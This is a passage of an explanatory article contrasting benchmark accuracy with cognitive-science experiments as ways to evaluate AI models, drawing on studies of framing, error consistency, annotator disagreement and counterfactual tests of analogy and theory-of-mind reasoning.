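# Benchmarks and Cognitive-Science Experiments as Tests of AI Models: What Answer Keys Miss About Human Behaviour

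## What is a benchmark, and what is a cognitive-science experiment?

To find out what an AI model can do or how it behaves, computer scientists mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with an answer key, on which a model gets an overall score. Cognitive scientists, who study how people perceive, reason and decide, use experiments in which they change one feature of a task, keep the rest the same, and see whether the answers change. They developed this method on people and now apply it to AI models too. The two methods can lead to quite different conclusions about the same model, because a benchmark counts right answers, while an experiment shows what changes the answers, whether or not they are right.

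### What a language model returns

Most of the models discussed here are language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes a text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) gives the example of a text that begins "So long and thanks for". If the model's vocabulary had only four words, it might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. The model answers questions in the same way. Its training text contains many questions followed by answers, so after "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and then "Darwin".

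If the program always picked the most probable token, the same question would get the same reply every time. The usual practice is to sample, that is, to draw a token at random according to the probabilities, so that about 44 runs in 100 would continue with "all" and 33 with "the". A setting called temperature (τ) controls how strongly the draw favours the leading candidates. The model first computes a raw score u for each token, and the probability of token i is then

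pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

At τ = 1 this gives the figures above. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, lowering τ to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises it to 0.95, so nearly every run starts the same way. At τ = 10 the four words have nearly equal probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.27.

A single sampled reply is therefore only one of many the model could have given. To learn what a model tends to answer, a researcher can ask the same question repeatedly and count how often each answer comes up. These counts are the model's response distribution for the question. Researchers can't always choose the temperature. According to Anthropic, which makes Claude, a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 returns an error if it sets the temperature to anything but the default.

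A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it on instructions paired with suitable responses, and after that on pairs of replies labelled to show which one people or another model preferred. The result is an instruction-tuned model. For a reasoning model, developers add a stage that depends on something very like an answer key. The model practises multi-step problems with a clear right answer, such as mathematics and logic puzzles, and learns to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

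### From item to accuracy

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice questions for medical and graduate-school exams. One question is "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?", with the options 75, 76, 22 and 23. The answer key gives 76. Subtracting 25 from 100 gives 75, which leaves out one end of the list.

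Researchers tested GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, by giving it a multiple-choice question followed by the word "Answer:". They compared the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and took the most probable as the model's answer, rather than sampling a reply. Each answer scores one if it matches the key and zero otherwise, and accuracy is the average score. The largest GPT-3 model reached 43.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

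*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset plus a metric that a community of researchers adopts for comparing methods. It traces the practice to speech recognition and machine translation in the 1980s. Fred Jelinek at IBM, with funding from the American defence research agency DARPA, promoted a scheme in which competing groups trained on the same public data and submitted their systems to one referee. Groups that had been getting new results twice a year could then check their progress every hour.

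*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine English language tasks on one website, which averaged each system's scores into a single number and ranked the systems on a public leaderboard. Any system that could produce answers could enter. MMLU also used a single number but was simpler to score. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions because free-form text is hard to grade.

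Benchmarks spread because they are cheap and quick to run and their results are easy to compare. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* accepts all the standard complaints about benchmarks, but still credits competition over benchmark scores with most of the field's progress. In image recognition, the ranking of models on one dataset largely carried over to others even where the accuracies did not, and a ranking is most of what a developer needs to choose between two designs. Company heads still cite their MMLU scores to shareholders, but the essay concludes that rankings of current language models on benchmarks that pool many tasks are not stable in this way.

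A score on a list of questions usually matters as a measure of some underlying ability. In the terms of the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the researcher wants to measure a construct, such as the ability to do mathematics, but can do so only through a task, such as multiplying three-digit numbers. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A model may pass by using a shortcut that has little to do with the ability, or fail because of something incidental about the task.

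### From hypothesis to effect

GLUE also came with a second, smaller set of sentence pairs, which its makers intended for analysis and explicitly not as a benchmark. They built many of the pairs by changing a sentence as little as possible. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird" implies "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the second sentence does not imply the first. Changing a word or two and seeing whether the answer changes is a small-scale version of a cognitive-science experiment.

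An experiment usually begins with a hypothesis about how people arrive at their answers. For example, *Design*, a chapter of the textbook *Experimentology*, describes a study by Young and colleagues (2007) that tested whether people judge an act by the actor's beliefs, by its outcome, or by both. Participants read about Grace, who puts a white powder in a friend's coffee. The researchers varied whether Grace believed the powder would do harm and whether it did. Each deliberate change is called a manipulation, and each resulting version of the story is called a condition. Two beliefs and two outcomes make four conditions. Ten participants rated how permissible the act was, from 1 (forbidden) to 4 (permissible).

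None of the ratings in Young and colleagues' experiment was right or wrong. The researchers were measuring the effect of each manipulation, which is the difference in responses between conditions, in the simplest case one average minus the other. To compare effects across studies that use different scales, researchers standardise this difference and call the result an effect size. Because Young and colleagues crossed the two manipulations, they could also test whether one effect depended on the other. They found that how much Grace's bad intentions mattered to people depended on whether the friend came to harm.

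The subtraction is informative only if nothing else differs between the conditions. The same chapter recounts a study in which participants' reaction speed seemed to depend on what a cartoon character believed. But participants also had to press a button to show they were paying attention, and this check came a few seconds later in the slow conditions than in the fast ones. When researchers removed the check or equalised its timing, the effect disappeared.

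People differ too, so if each participant sees only one condition, the experimenter assigns them at random to keep the groups from differing systematically. Alternatively, the experimenter can show every participant all the conditions. This typically takes between half and an eighth as many people, but participants may notice the contrast between conditions and answer accordingly.

### The disease problem

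*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports a well-known effect on a question that has no correct answer. Tversky and Kahneman asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease, likely to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs against it. One group of 152 students read the outcomes described as lives saved, while another group of 155 read the same outcomes described as lives lost.

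| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Chose certain option | Chose gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% | 28% |
| Lives lost | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 live, 400 die, so the two certain options are the same program, and so are the two gambles. The gamble also saves 200 people on average (a third of 600), so neither option is better by expected lives saved. A cautious person can reasonably choose the certain option, and a bolder person can reasonably choose the gamble.

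Letting the wording decide is hard to defend. Tversky and Kahneman treat it as an elementary requirement of rational choice that a preference should not reverse when only the description changes. Yet the share choosing the certain option fell by 50 percentage points from one wording to the other. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the people in them would have chosen differently under the other wording. The reversal also appeared among university faculty and physicians. Tversky and Kahneman explain it by proposing that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and tend to avoid risk when they think of gains and seek it when they think of losses.

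If a benchmark included both versions and its key marked the certain option as correct, the students' accuracy over the two items would be about 47%. People flipping coins would score about the same, but their choices would not depend on the wording. Marking the gamble as correct instead would give 53%, which is no more informative. The departure from rationality is the shift in answers between the two wordings, which a key that marks each answer separately cannot record.

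Researchers can ask a language model the same pair of questions, using repeated runs or different models in place of participants. Some published studies of classic effects of this kind find the human pattern in models, while others find marked departures from it.

### Human-level and human-like

A model is human-level on a task if it is as accurate as people. It is human-like if it resembles people in its errors, uncertainty and variation, whatever its accuracy. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) draw roughly this distinction in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*. They define human-likeness by behaviour, so a system could give human-like answers through a process unlike human thinking.

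A pocket calculator exceeds human-level performance at multiplication, but it isn't human-like, because it doesn't make human mistakes such as forgetting to carry a digit. Conversely, a model can be human-like but less accurate. If it were asked how many whole numbers are in the list from 25 to 100, inclusive, and answered 75 about as often as people do, it would be human-like on that item but lose accuracy, because the correct answer is 76.

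"Human-level" also depends on which humans a model is compared with. On MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues measured 34.5% accuracy for crowd workers without special training and estimated 89.8% for experts, partly by educated guesswork. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, above the crowd workers but far below the estimate for experts.

A perfect benchmark score also does not guarantee that a model answers as people do. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people items from nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, social situations and moral permissibility. On average, the participants' answers matched the key on 69.7% of trials. A model that always matched the key would therefore disagree with people about 30% of the time on these items.

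Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present *COGGYM*, a large collection of cognitive-science experiments for comparing models with people. They name three features of human behaviour that benchmark accuracy rarely captures: systematic biases, graded judgments and individual differences. A systematic bias is a predictable departure from a norm of correct or consistent judgment, such as the shift in the disease problem.

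A graded judgment is a response by degree, such as rating a remark 70 out of 100 for supportiveness, where a benchmark would force a choice between "supportive" and "unsupportive". It differs from confidence, since someone may be quite certain that a remark is only mildly supportive. Ying and colleagues therefore had participants give their judgment and their confidence on separate scales.

Individual differences are stable differences between people in how they answer. Ying and colleagues point to The Dress, a photograph that became famous because people strongly disagreed about the colours of the garment in it. The dress has a true colour, so an answer key is possible, but scoring viewers against it would count many of them as wrong and miss an interesting fact about human vision. But a split in the answers does not by itself prove that there are stable differences between people. The 28%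 of students who gambled in the lives-saved version may have been habitual risk-takers, or they may have been undecided and might have answered differently the next day. Researchers would have to ask the same people more questions to find out. A split is even harder to interpret with a language model, because sampling alone will spread a single model's answers over several options.

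## What does a score against an answer key throw away?

For a test of N items, accuracy is the average of the marks c₁ to c_N, each of which is 1 or 0:

accuracy = (c₁ + c₂ + ... + c_N) / N

The average depends only on how many items the model got wrong, so it doesn't show which ones. If a model gets 70 of 100 items right, its 30 errors could be any of about 3 × 10²⁵ different combinations of items.

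### Same score, different errors

Suppose the items are 100 logic problems, each asking whether a conclusion follows from some premises. All the conclusions are valid, meaning they must be true if the premises are, so the key is "yes" every time. Half of the conclusions are believable, such as "robins have feathers", which follows from "all birds have feathers" and "robins are birds". The other half are unbelievable, such as "whales can walk", which follows just as well from "all mammals can walk" and "whales are mammals". Two models answer every problem twice, so each model gives 100 answers for believable conclusions and 100 for unbelievable ones.

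| | Correct on believable conclusions | Correct on unbelievable conclusions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 70% |
| Model B | 95 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 70% |

The two models tie on a leaderboard, but model A does equally well on both kinds of problem, while model B is nearly perfect on one and worse than chance on the other. People tend to make the same kind of errors as model B. Psychologists call this belief bias, and researchers have since looked for it in language models.

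Averaging each half separately reveals the difference. But benchmarks don't usually mark which problems belong in which half, so someone has to suspect that believability matters and then sort the problems by it.

Accuracy also ignores which wrong answer a model gives. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an image classifier that mistakes a dog for a cat. It would probably work better on new pictures than one that mistakes the dog for a truck, but both errors lower accuracy by the same amount.

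A score against an answer key also discards the model's probabilities, as Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. On a question with two options, a model that gives the correct one a probability of 0.51 gets the same mark as a model that gives it 0.99. A model that gives it 0.49 gets no marks, although it hardly differs from the first.

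### Error consistency

With the marks for individual items, a researcher can check whether two respondents go wrong in the same places. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure for this called error consistency. They adapted it from Cohen's kappa (κ), a much older statistic for agreement between raters:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

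Two respondents agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. If their accuracies are p and q and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on a share pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) of the items. Two such respondents who are each 70% accurate will agree on a share of 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. In every row of the following table, both respondents get 70 of 100 items right.

| Both right | Both wrong | Only one right | Observed agreement | κ |
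|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 60 | 0.40 | −0.43 |
| 49 | 9 | 42 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 65 | 25 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 70 | 30 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ in terms of copying when two respondents are equally accurate. A κ of 0.76 is the expected value if the second respondent copied the first on 76% of the items and answered the rest independently.

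Geirhos and colleagues compared image classifiers with people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. In one experiment, each picture combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The average κ between two people was 0.33. It was only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard classifier, and the same between people and CORnet-S, a network whose designers had modelled it on the primate visual system. The two networks had a κ of 0.71 with each other, so the brain-inspired design had done little to make CORnet-S's errors more like people's.

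Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people and these classifiers probably use very different strategies. They don't infer a shared strategy from a high κ, because similar errors are necessary for one but don't prove it. For example, two sorting programs can return the same list every time using different steps.

A moderate κ may also simply reflect differences in difficulty between items, because the formula for chance agreement assumes that all items are equally hard. If two models both show model B's pattern, 95% on believable conclusions and 45% on unbelievable ones, and their errors are otherwise unrelated, they will agree on 90.5% of the believable problems and 50.5% of the unbelievable ones. That is 70.5% overall, which gives a κ of 0.30. The same calculation for model A and model B gives 0. So κ shows that the first pair have something in common, but it doesn't identify belief bias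 as the cause. If the unbelievable problems happened to have longer premises, two models that struggle with long premises would get the same κ.

Differences in accuracy also limit κ. If one respondent gets 95% right and another 70%, they can agree on at most 75% of the items, against 68% by chance, so κ cannot exceed 0.22. If one of them is perfect, κ is 0 whatever the other does. This makes κ hard to use for comparing people with much more accurate models. It is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items. When they reanalysed earlier results on vision, they still found the gap between people and machines, but many of the reported differences between models were not statistically significant.

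Another problem with κ is that it counts two different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question as agreement. Goel and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities each model gives to each option, instead of whether its answer was right or wrong. They found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both erred on a question in HELM, a public collection of benchmark results, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average.

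Some of this agreement is due to the questions. On the MMLU question about the list from 25 to 100, hardly anyone who gets it wrong will pick 22 rather than 75. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by estimating chance agreement for each question from other models' answers. Even with this correction, agreement between models does not show whether people make the same mistakes.

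### Where the key comes from

Anyone can check the key to the counting question by counting, but many benchmarks have no such check. In image classification, as Peterson and colleagues describe, the dataset's creators either decide for themselves what a picture shows or ask several people and keep the most common answer.

In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) studied what the second method leaves out. In natural language inference, a respondent reads a context and a statement, and decides whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. In two popular benchmarks for this task, SNLI and MNLI, the answer key is the label chosen by the majority of five people. Nie and colleagues collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 items from these benchmarks on which only three of the five had agreed,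 and for each of 1,532 items from a third dataset, αNLI. They published all the labels as ChaosNLI.

In one item, a person glides at sunrise with a huge parachute attached, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety with the parachute. Three of the five original annotators chose "definitely correct", which became the key. Of the 100 new annotators, 50 agreed and 50 chose "neither". In another item, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five called this definitely correct, but 93 of the new annotators chose "neither", presumably because people sometimes wear headphones with nothing playing.

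The new majority label differed from the old key on 25% of the selected SNLI items and 32% of the selected MNLI items. Nie and colleagues had chosen these items because they were contentious, and the changed ones make up only about 4% and 5% of the full sets. They also relabelled the whole development set of αNLI, whose key relied on a single annotator, and the new majority differed from that key on 11% of items.

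If 60% of people would give an item one label and 40% another, a majority of five randomly chosen annotators will favour the less popular label about 32% of the time. Asking more people fixes this, but a key with one label per item still doesn't record how people were divided. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, describe an item on which 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third. A model loses the same mark for choosing the second label as for the third, though three times as many people choose the second. When Li, Yu and Li pooled the answers of 32 language models, the result matched the human splits in ChaosNLI only about as well as two to four randomly drawn human labels per item would.

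Splits could also come from careless clicking. To prevent this, Nie and colleagues gave applicants a test of five easy items, which about 40% failed for SNLI and MNLI. They admitted only those who passed and kept checking them with more easy items. For 200 items from each of the three sets, they then collected another 100 labels per item from a separate group. The second group's splits were close to the first group's, so most of the disagreement is not random. The labels don't record how sure people were, because the instructions told uncertain annotators to pick the best category anyway.

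Peterson and colleagues collected 511,400 human judgments on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories such as cat, dog and ship. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, keeps all the judgments, about 50 per image. On some images, a conventionally trained classifier had the same first choice as people but ranked the alternatives quite differently, and its answers were still scored as correct.

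When Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of classifier on the split of human labels for each image instead of a single label, average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images. On images that differed most from the training set, such as zebras that the classifier had to label as horses, it rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. Spreading probability over several labels can help a classifier even if the spread is arbitrary, so they also tested artificial spreads and concluded that the resemblance to human uncertainty mattered. The gains are small, but they suggest that a majority vote discards useful information.

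A majority-vote key can also make a model look superhuman. Suppose that on every item 70% of people choose one label and 30% choose another. The average person scores 70%, while a model that has learned only to predict the majority label scores 100%. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found a mild version of this with three human coders per text. Language models generally agreed more with the majority label than with individual coders. According to *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025), developers encourage this by optimising models to predict majority labels, especially when training them on problems with checkable answers.

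The effect is strongest on the items that people dispute. The language models that Nie and colleagues tested in 2020 were about 90% accurate where annotators agreed most and about 50% accurate where they agreed least. Once models have solved the easy items, further progress largely means getting better at guessing which answer narrowly won the annotators' vote. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) sensibly suggests scoring agreed and disputed items separately.

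### People's answers to nine benchmarks

In ChaosNLI and CIFAR-10H, people still had to choose one label, but Ying and colleagues let people give graded answers. They drew 30 items at random from each of nine benchmarks. Seven came from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. The other two, BigToM and the ambiguous story task, test reasoning about what other people think and intend. The 117 participants gave 2,685 answers in total and matched the key 69.7% of the time on average.

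For a yes-or-no question, participants moved a slider along a scale from 0 to 100. For a question with several written options, each option had its own slider. After each answer, participants rated their confidence on a second scale.

The keys contain categories and the participants gave numbers, so Ying and colleagues had to convert the numbers into categories. On a yes-or-no question, they counted an answer as correct if the slider was on the same side of 50 as the key. Where each option had its own slider, they took the highest-rated option as the participant's choice. For social support, which has three categories on one scale, they counted 1 to 33 as unsupportive, 34 to 66 as neutral and 67 to 100 as supportive.

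| Task | Options | Answers collected | Agreement with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social support | 3 | 330 | 45% |
| Ambiguous stories | 4 | 120 | 53% |
| Social situations (Social IQA) | 3 | 180 | 68% |
| Moral permissibility | 2 | 330 | 72% |
| Irony | 2 | 270 | 73% |
| Fantasy reasoning | 2 | 210 | 73% |
| Dark humour | 2 | 660 | 73% |
| Beliefs and actions (BigToM) | 2 | 285 | 82% |
| Simple ethical questions | 2 or 3 | 300 | 88% |

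The 69.7% is the plain average of the nine percentages. Weighting each task by its number of answers gives 70.8%, so the choice of average makes little difference.

One of the social support items, the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art," is labelled unsupportive in the answer key. Participants rated its supportiveness 69.4 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 21.6, and most ratings were between 50 and 100. The key is hard to defend as a record of how these people understood the remark.

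But the people who made the answer key may have had more context than the study's participants. The task comes from a dataset of replies in online discussions, where annotators rated pairs of posts and replies by degree of support. Participants in the new study saw only the remark. Another item reads "It's been five days, no answer, I'll delete Jmabel", and readers can't tell whether that is supportive without the rest of the conversation. Missing context probably explains some of the disagreement on this task.

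The conversion also matters here, because a participant who would have picked "supportive" from a list, but set the slider to 60 because the support was mild, counts as having answered "neutral". This doesn't change the result for the remark about her art, since neither answer matches the key, but it could raise or lower the 45% for the whole task. Ying and colleagues also describe 45% as below chance, which they put at 50%. By their own rule, chance is one divided by the number of options, which is 33% for three options. The participants therefore did better than guessing, though they still disagreed with the key more than half the time.

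Other items show how much the conversion discards. In one, Jan searches the house because she is scared that a robber could be there, and the question is why she did this. The options are "be safe", "was afraid of criminals" and "secure", and the second is the key's answer. Most participants rated all three as highly likely, so a point or two on a slider could decide whether they were marked right. In an ethics item, nearly everyone rated trying to change a man's political views above beating him to death, which matches the key. Yet most gave the preferred option only 50 to 80, apparently because they had doubts about trying to change his views. The score for this item shows near-perfect agreement with the key but leaves out these moderate ratings and any doubts behind them.

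Ying and colleagues report that participants often gave intermediate ratings with high confidence, so uncertainty alone doesn't explain those ratings. On some irony and fantasy items, ratings clustered at opposite ends of the scale, and confidence was again high on average. But participants often reported low confidence on social support, moral permissibility and fantasy reasoning, so uncertainty explains some of the spread. Each item received only about 4 to 22 ratings, depending on the task, so the shape of any single item's distribution is quite uncertain.

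Ordinary multiple choice, where no conversion is necessary, provides independent evidence that people can disagree about an item while being fairly sure of their answers. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026), five annotators labelled each of 225 natural language inference items and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Average confidence was 5.4 on items where all five agreed and 4.7 where they split three to two, still well above the middle of the scale. The averages were almost the same when the same annotators judged each statement against a photograph instead of a text.

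Riedler and colleagues also asked annotators to explain their labels. For the items where the pattern of disagreement changed between text and photograph, they compared 850 pairs of explanations, each pair from one annotator. In 157 pairs, the annotator gave the same label both times but for a different reason. A dataset that keeps every label but no explanations will not record this variation.

The 69.7% figure is not an estimate for benchmarks in general, because Ying and colleagues chose these benchmarks largely for their subjective tasks. An answer that differs from the key also doesn't always show a problem with the key. In BigToM, many questions about what a character believes have a definite answer given the story, and some of the 18% of answers that differ from the key are presumably mistakes. For a subject like mathematics, mistakes would be the first explanation to consider. Untrained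 crowd workers got most MMLU questions wrong, but that is not a reason to change the key to a medical exam.

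## How does an experiment show what accuracy cannot?

Model B, the hypothetical model in the logic example, correctly judged 95% of the believable conclusions and 45% of the unbelievable ones. Belief bias would explain the gap, but so would longer premises in the unbelievable problems. An experiment can distinguish between two such explanations by creating a situation where they predict different answers.

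If belief bias is the cause, model B should accept an argument more often when its conclusion is believable, even if nothing else changes. The experimenter therefore writes the problems in pairs. One argument might be "All mammals live in water, and whales are mammals, so whales live in water", and its partner replaces "water" with "trees". The two have the same form and length, but only the first has a believable conclusion. The experimenter gives the first argument a false premise because the second, a valid argument with a false conclusion, must have one. Otherwise the two arguments would also differ in whether their premises were true.

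If model B still accepts the believable conclusions much more often, premise length cannot be the reason, because it is the same in both conditions. If the gap disappears, length or something that varied with it was probably responsible.

### Two manipulations at once

Every conclusion so far has been valid, so a model that accepts any plausible conclusion looks the same as one that reasons worse when a conclusion is implausible. Adding invalid problems separates the two. Crossing validity with believability gives four conditions, which psychologists call a factorial design. The table shows two invented sets of responses from model B, as the share of conclusions it accepts.

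| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 95% | 45% | 55% | 5% | 70% |
| Version 2 | 95% | 45% | 30% | 30% | 70% |

In version 1, believability adds 50 percentage points whether or not the conclusion follows. In version 2, it adds 50 points to valid conclusions and nothing to invalid ones. An interaction is the difference between these two differences:

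- Version 1: (95 − 45) − (55 − 5) = 0
- Version 2: (95 − 45) − (30 − 30) = 50

Both versions are 70% accurate, but Version 1 is just more likely to answer "yes" when the conclusion is believable. Version 2 accepts valid conclusions 65 percentage points more often than invalid ones when they are believable, but only 15 points more often when they are not, so disbelief seems to interfere with the reasoning itself. Interactions need some care when scores are close to 0 or 100%, because those scores have little room to move.

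### Clever Hans and the helpful triangle

Matching the conditions rules out only the rival explanations that the experimenter has thought of. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a talk at the AI conference NeurIPS in 2025, describes two cases from psychology that show what can happen when the experimenter misses one.

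Clever Hans was a German horse who became famous in 1904 for answering questions about arithmetic, clocks and music by tapping a hoof. People suspected that the trainer was passing on the answers, but Hans could perform without him, and an official study concluded that the abilities were real. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether Hans could see the questioner's face. Hans needed a questioner who knew the answer and whose face he could see. He had learned to stop tapping when the questioner's expression changed, and Pfungst could not suppress the change even when he tried.

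Asking Hans more questions in the usual way would only have made it look more likely that the horse could think. Removing the trainer was a sensible control, but it ruled out only one source of hints.

The second case began in 2007, when a team led by J. K. Hamlin put on a puppet show for infants using wooden shapes. A circle tried to climb a hill. In one episode a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. Afterwards, infants as young as six months nearly always reached for the helper. Control experiments suggested that they weren't just choosing upward movement, and Hamlin's team concluded that infants prefer those who help.

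In 2012 a group led by D. Scarf noticed that the circle bounced after being helped to the top, while nothing bounced in the hindering episode. They made the circle bounce at the top after being helped, at the bottom after being hindered, or in both episodes. Infants preferred the character from the episode with bouncing, and split evenly when both episodes had it. Hamlin replied in 2015 that Scarf's puppets had also differed from the originals in subtle ways that might have hidden what the circle was trying to do. In 2024, a replication of the original study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

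Hamlin's reply raises the general problem that a control can itself change more than one thing. The 2024 result raises a more basic problem, because researchers had spent years arguing over the cause of an effect that a much larger study did not find.

### Analogies in an altered alphabet

Mitchell considers such exchanges normal in psychology and too rare in AI research. One exception concerns letter-string analogies, in which the solver sees "a b c d" change to "a b c e" and has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m". In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 students on most types of these problems.

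Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 was relying on problems in its training text that resembled the test problems. They reasoned that a solver who understands the analogy should do about as well with a made-up alphabet, so they put a scrambled one in front of each problem. GPT-3 did much worse than people on nearly all problem types.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the alphabet more systematically. They made 28 alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and others from symbols such as % and &. They also printed the ordinary alphabet before the unaltered problems, so that the conditions differed only in the alphabet. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well throughout, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got worse, especially with symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets,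 people solved 75% of these problems and GPT-4 solved 45%. On harder problems both people and models did badly, so changing the alphabet could make little difference.

To check whether the models had understood the instruction to use a new alphabet, Lewis and Mitchell asked them which letter came before or after a given letter in that alphabet. GPT-4 was right at least 97% of the time, even for displaced letters.

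Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied with another explanation in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They argued that an altered alphabet forces the solver to work out each letter's position, and that language models are bad at counting. When GPT-4 could write and run code, it used code to find the positions and did about as well as people. Lewis and Mitchell answered that nobody needs to know that a letter is 21st in the alphabet to see which one follows it.

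The code experiment also has a weakness. In the condition without code, Webb and colleagues told GPT-4 to give only the answer. In the condition with code, they let it reply freely, and it usually wrote out its reasoning. They also used different temperatures in the two conditions. The improvement could therefore come from the code, the written reasoning or both. A third condition, with free replies but no code, would help to separate their effects.

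Lewis and Mitchell found a clearer interaction in digit matrices, which are 3 × 3 grids of numbers with one entry missing. In the original version, the missing entry is always at the bottom right. They moved it to a random position and, separately, replaced the digits with symbols.

| | Original | Gap moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

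On the original version, GPT-4 would count as better than people. Moving the gap lowered GPT-4's score by 33 points, while people's scores rose slightly, an interaction of about 39 points. GPT-4 correctly identified the gap in all nine positions of a simple example, so the drop did not come from failing to locate it. A plausible reason is that a model trained to continue text can fill a gap at the end just by continuing.

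Even a high average can hide an effect of this kind. On 18 problems about analogies between stories, GPT-4 averaged 86% correct and people 78%. But GPT-4 got all 18 right when the correct story came first and only 13 when it came second. The order made no difference to people. Eighteen problems is a small sample, though Lewis and Mitchell had noticed a similar imbalance in data that Webb's team collected earlier.

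### False-belief stories

Researchers have used the same method to test whether models can follow what people believe. In one story written for this purpose, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam reads the label but can't see inside, and the model has to answer what she thinks is in the bag. In early 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 usually solved such problems, as most people do.

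Tomer Ullman, in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), made small changes to the story that should reverse the answer. In one version the bag was transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would expect chocolate. Its correct answer to the original story was therefore weak evidence that it tracked what Sam could see. Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a good average score.

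Kosinski responded by building the controls into the test. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), each of 40 tasks had one false-belief story, three similar stories in which the character was not mistaken, and a reversed copy of all four. A model had to get all eight stories right to pass the task. GPT-3.5 passed 20% of the tasks. GPT-4 passed 75%, about as many as six-year-olds in earlier studies. So the failure that Ullman found in GPT-3.5 was much less common in GPT-4, even under stricter scoring.

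### ConceptARC and the intended rule

A researcher can ask the solver to explain the answer instead of altering the problem. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a benchmark of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev and colleagues (2023) made a simpler set of puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside".

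Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave the 480 ConceptARC puzzles to three reasoning models and asked for each puzzle's rule as well as the finished grid. The models received each grid as text, with a digit for each colour. The researchers compared the models' answers with those people gave in the 2023 study. OpenAI's o3 got up to 77% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people.

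Some of the correct grids came with odd rules. One puzzle shows a row of colours, each labelled with a digit, and asks for the middle one. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the rarest digits, sorting them by size and taking the second smallest. This rule fitted all the examples and happened to give the right grid, but it relied on the numerical order of the labels, which was not supposed to matter.

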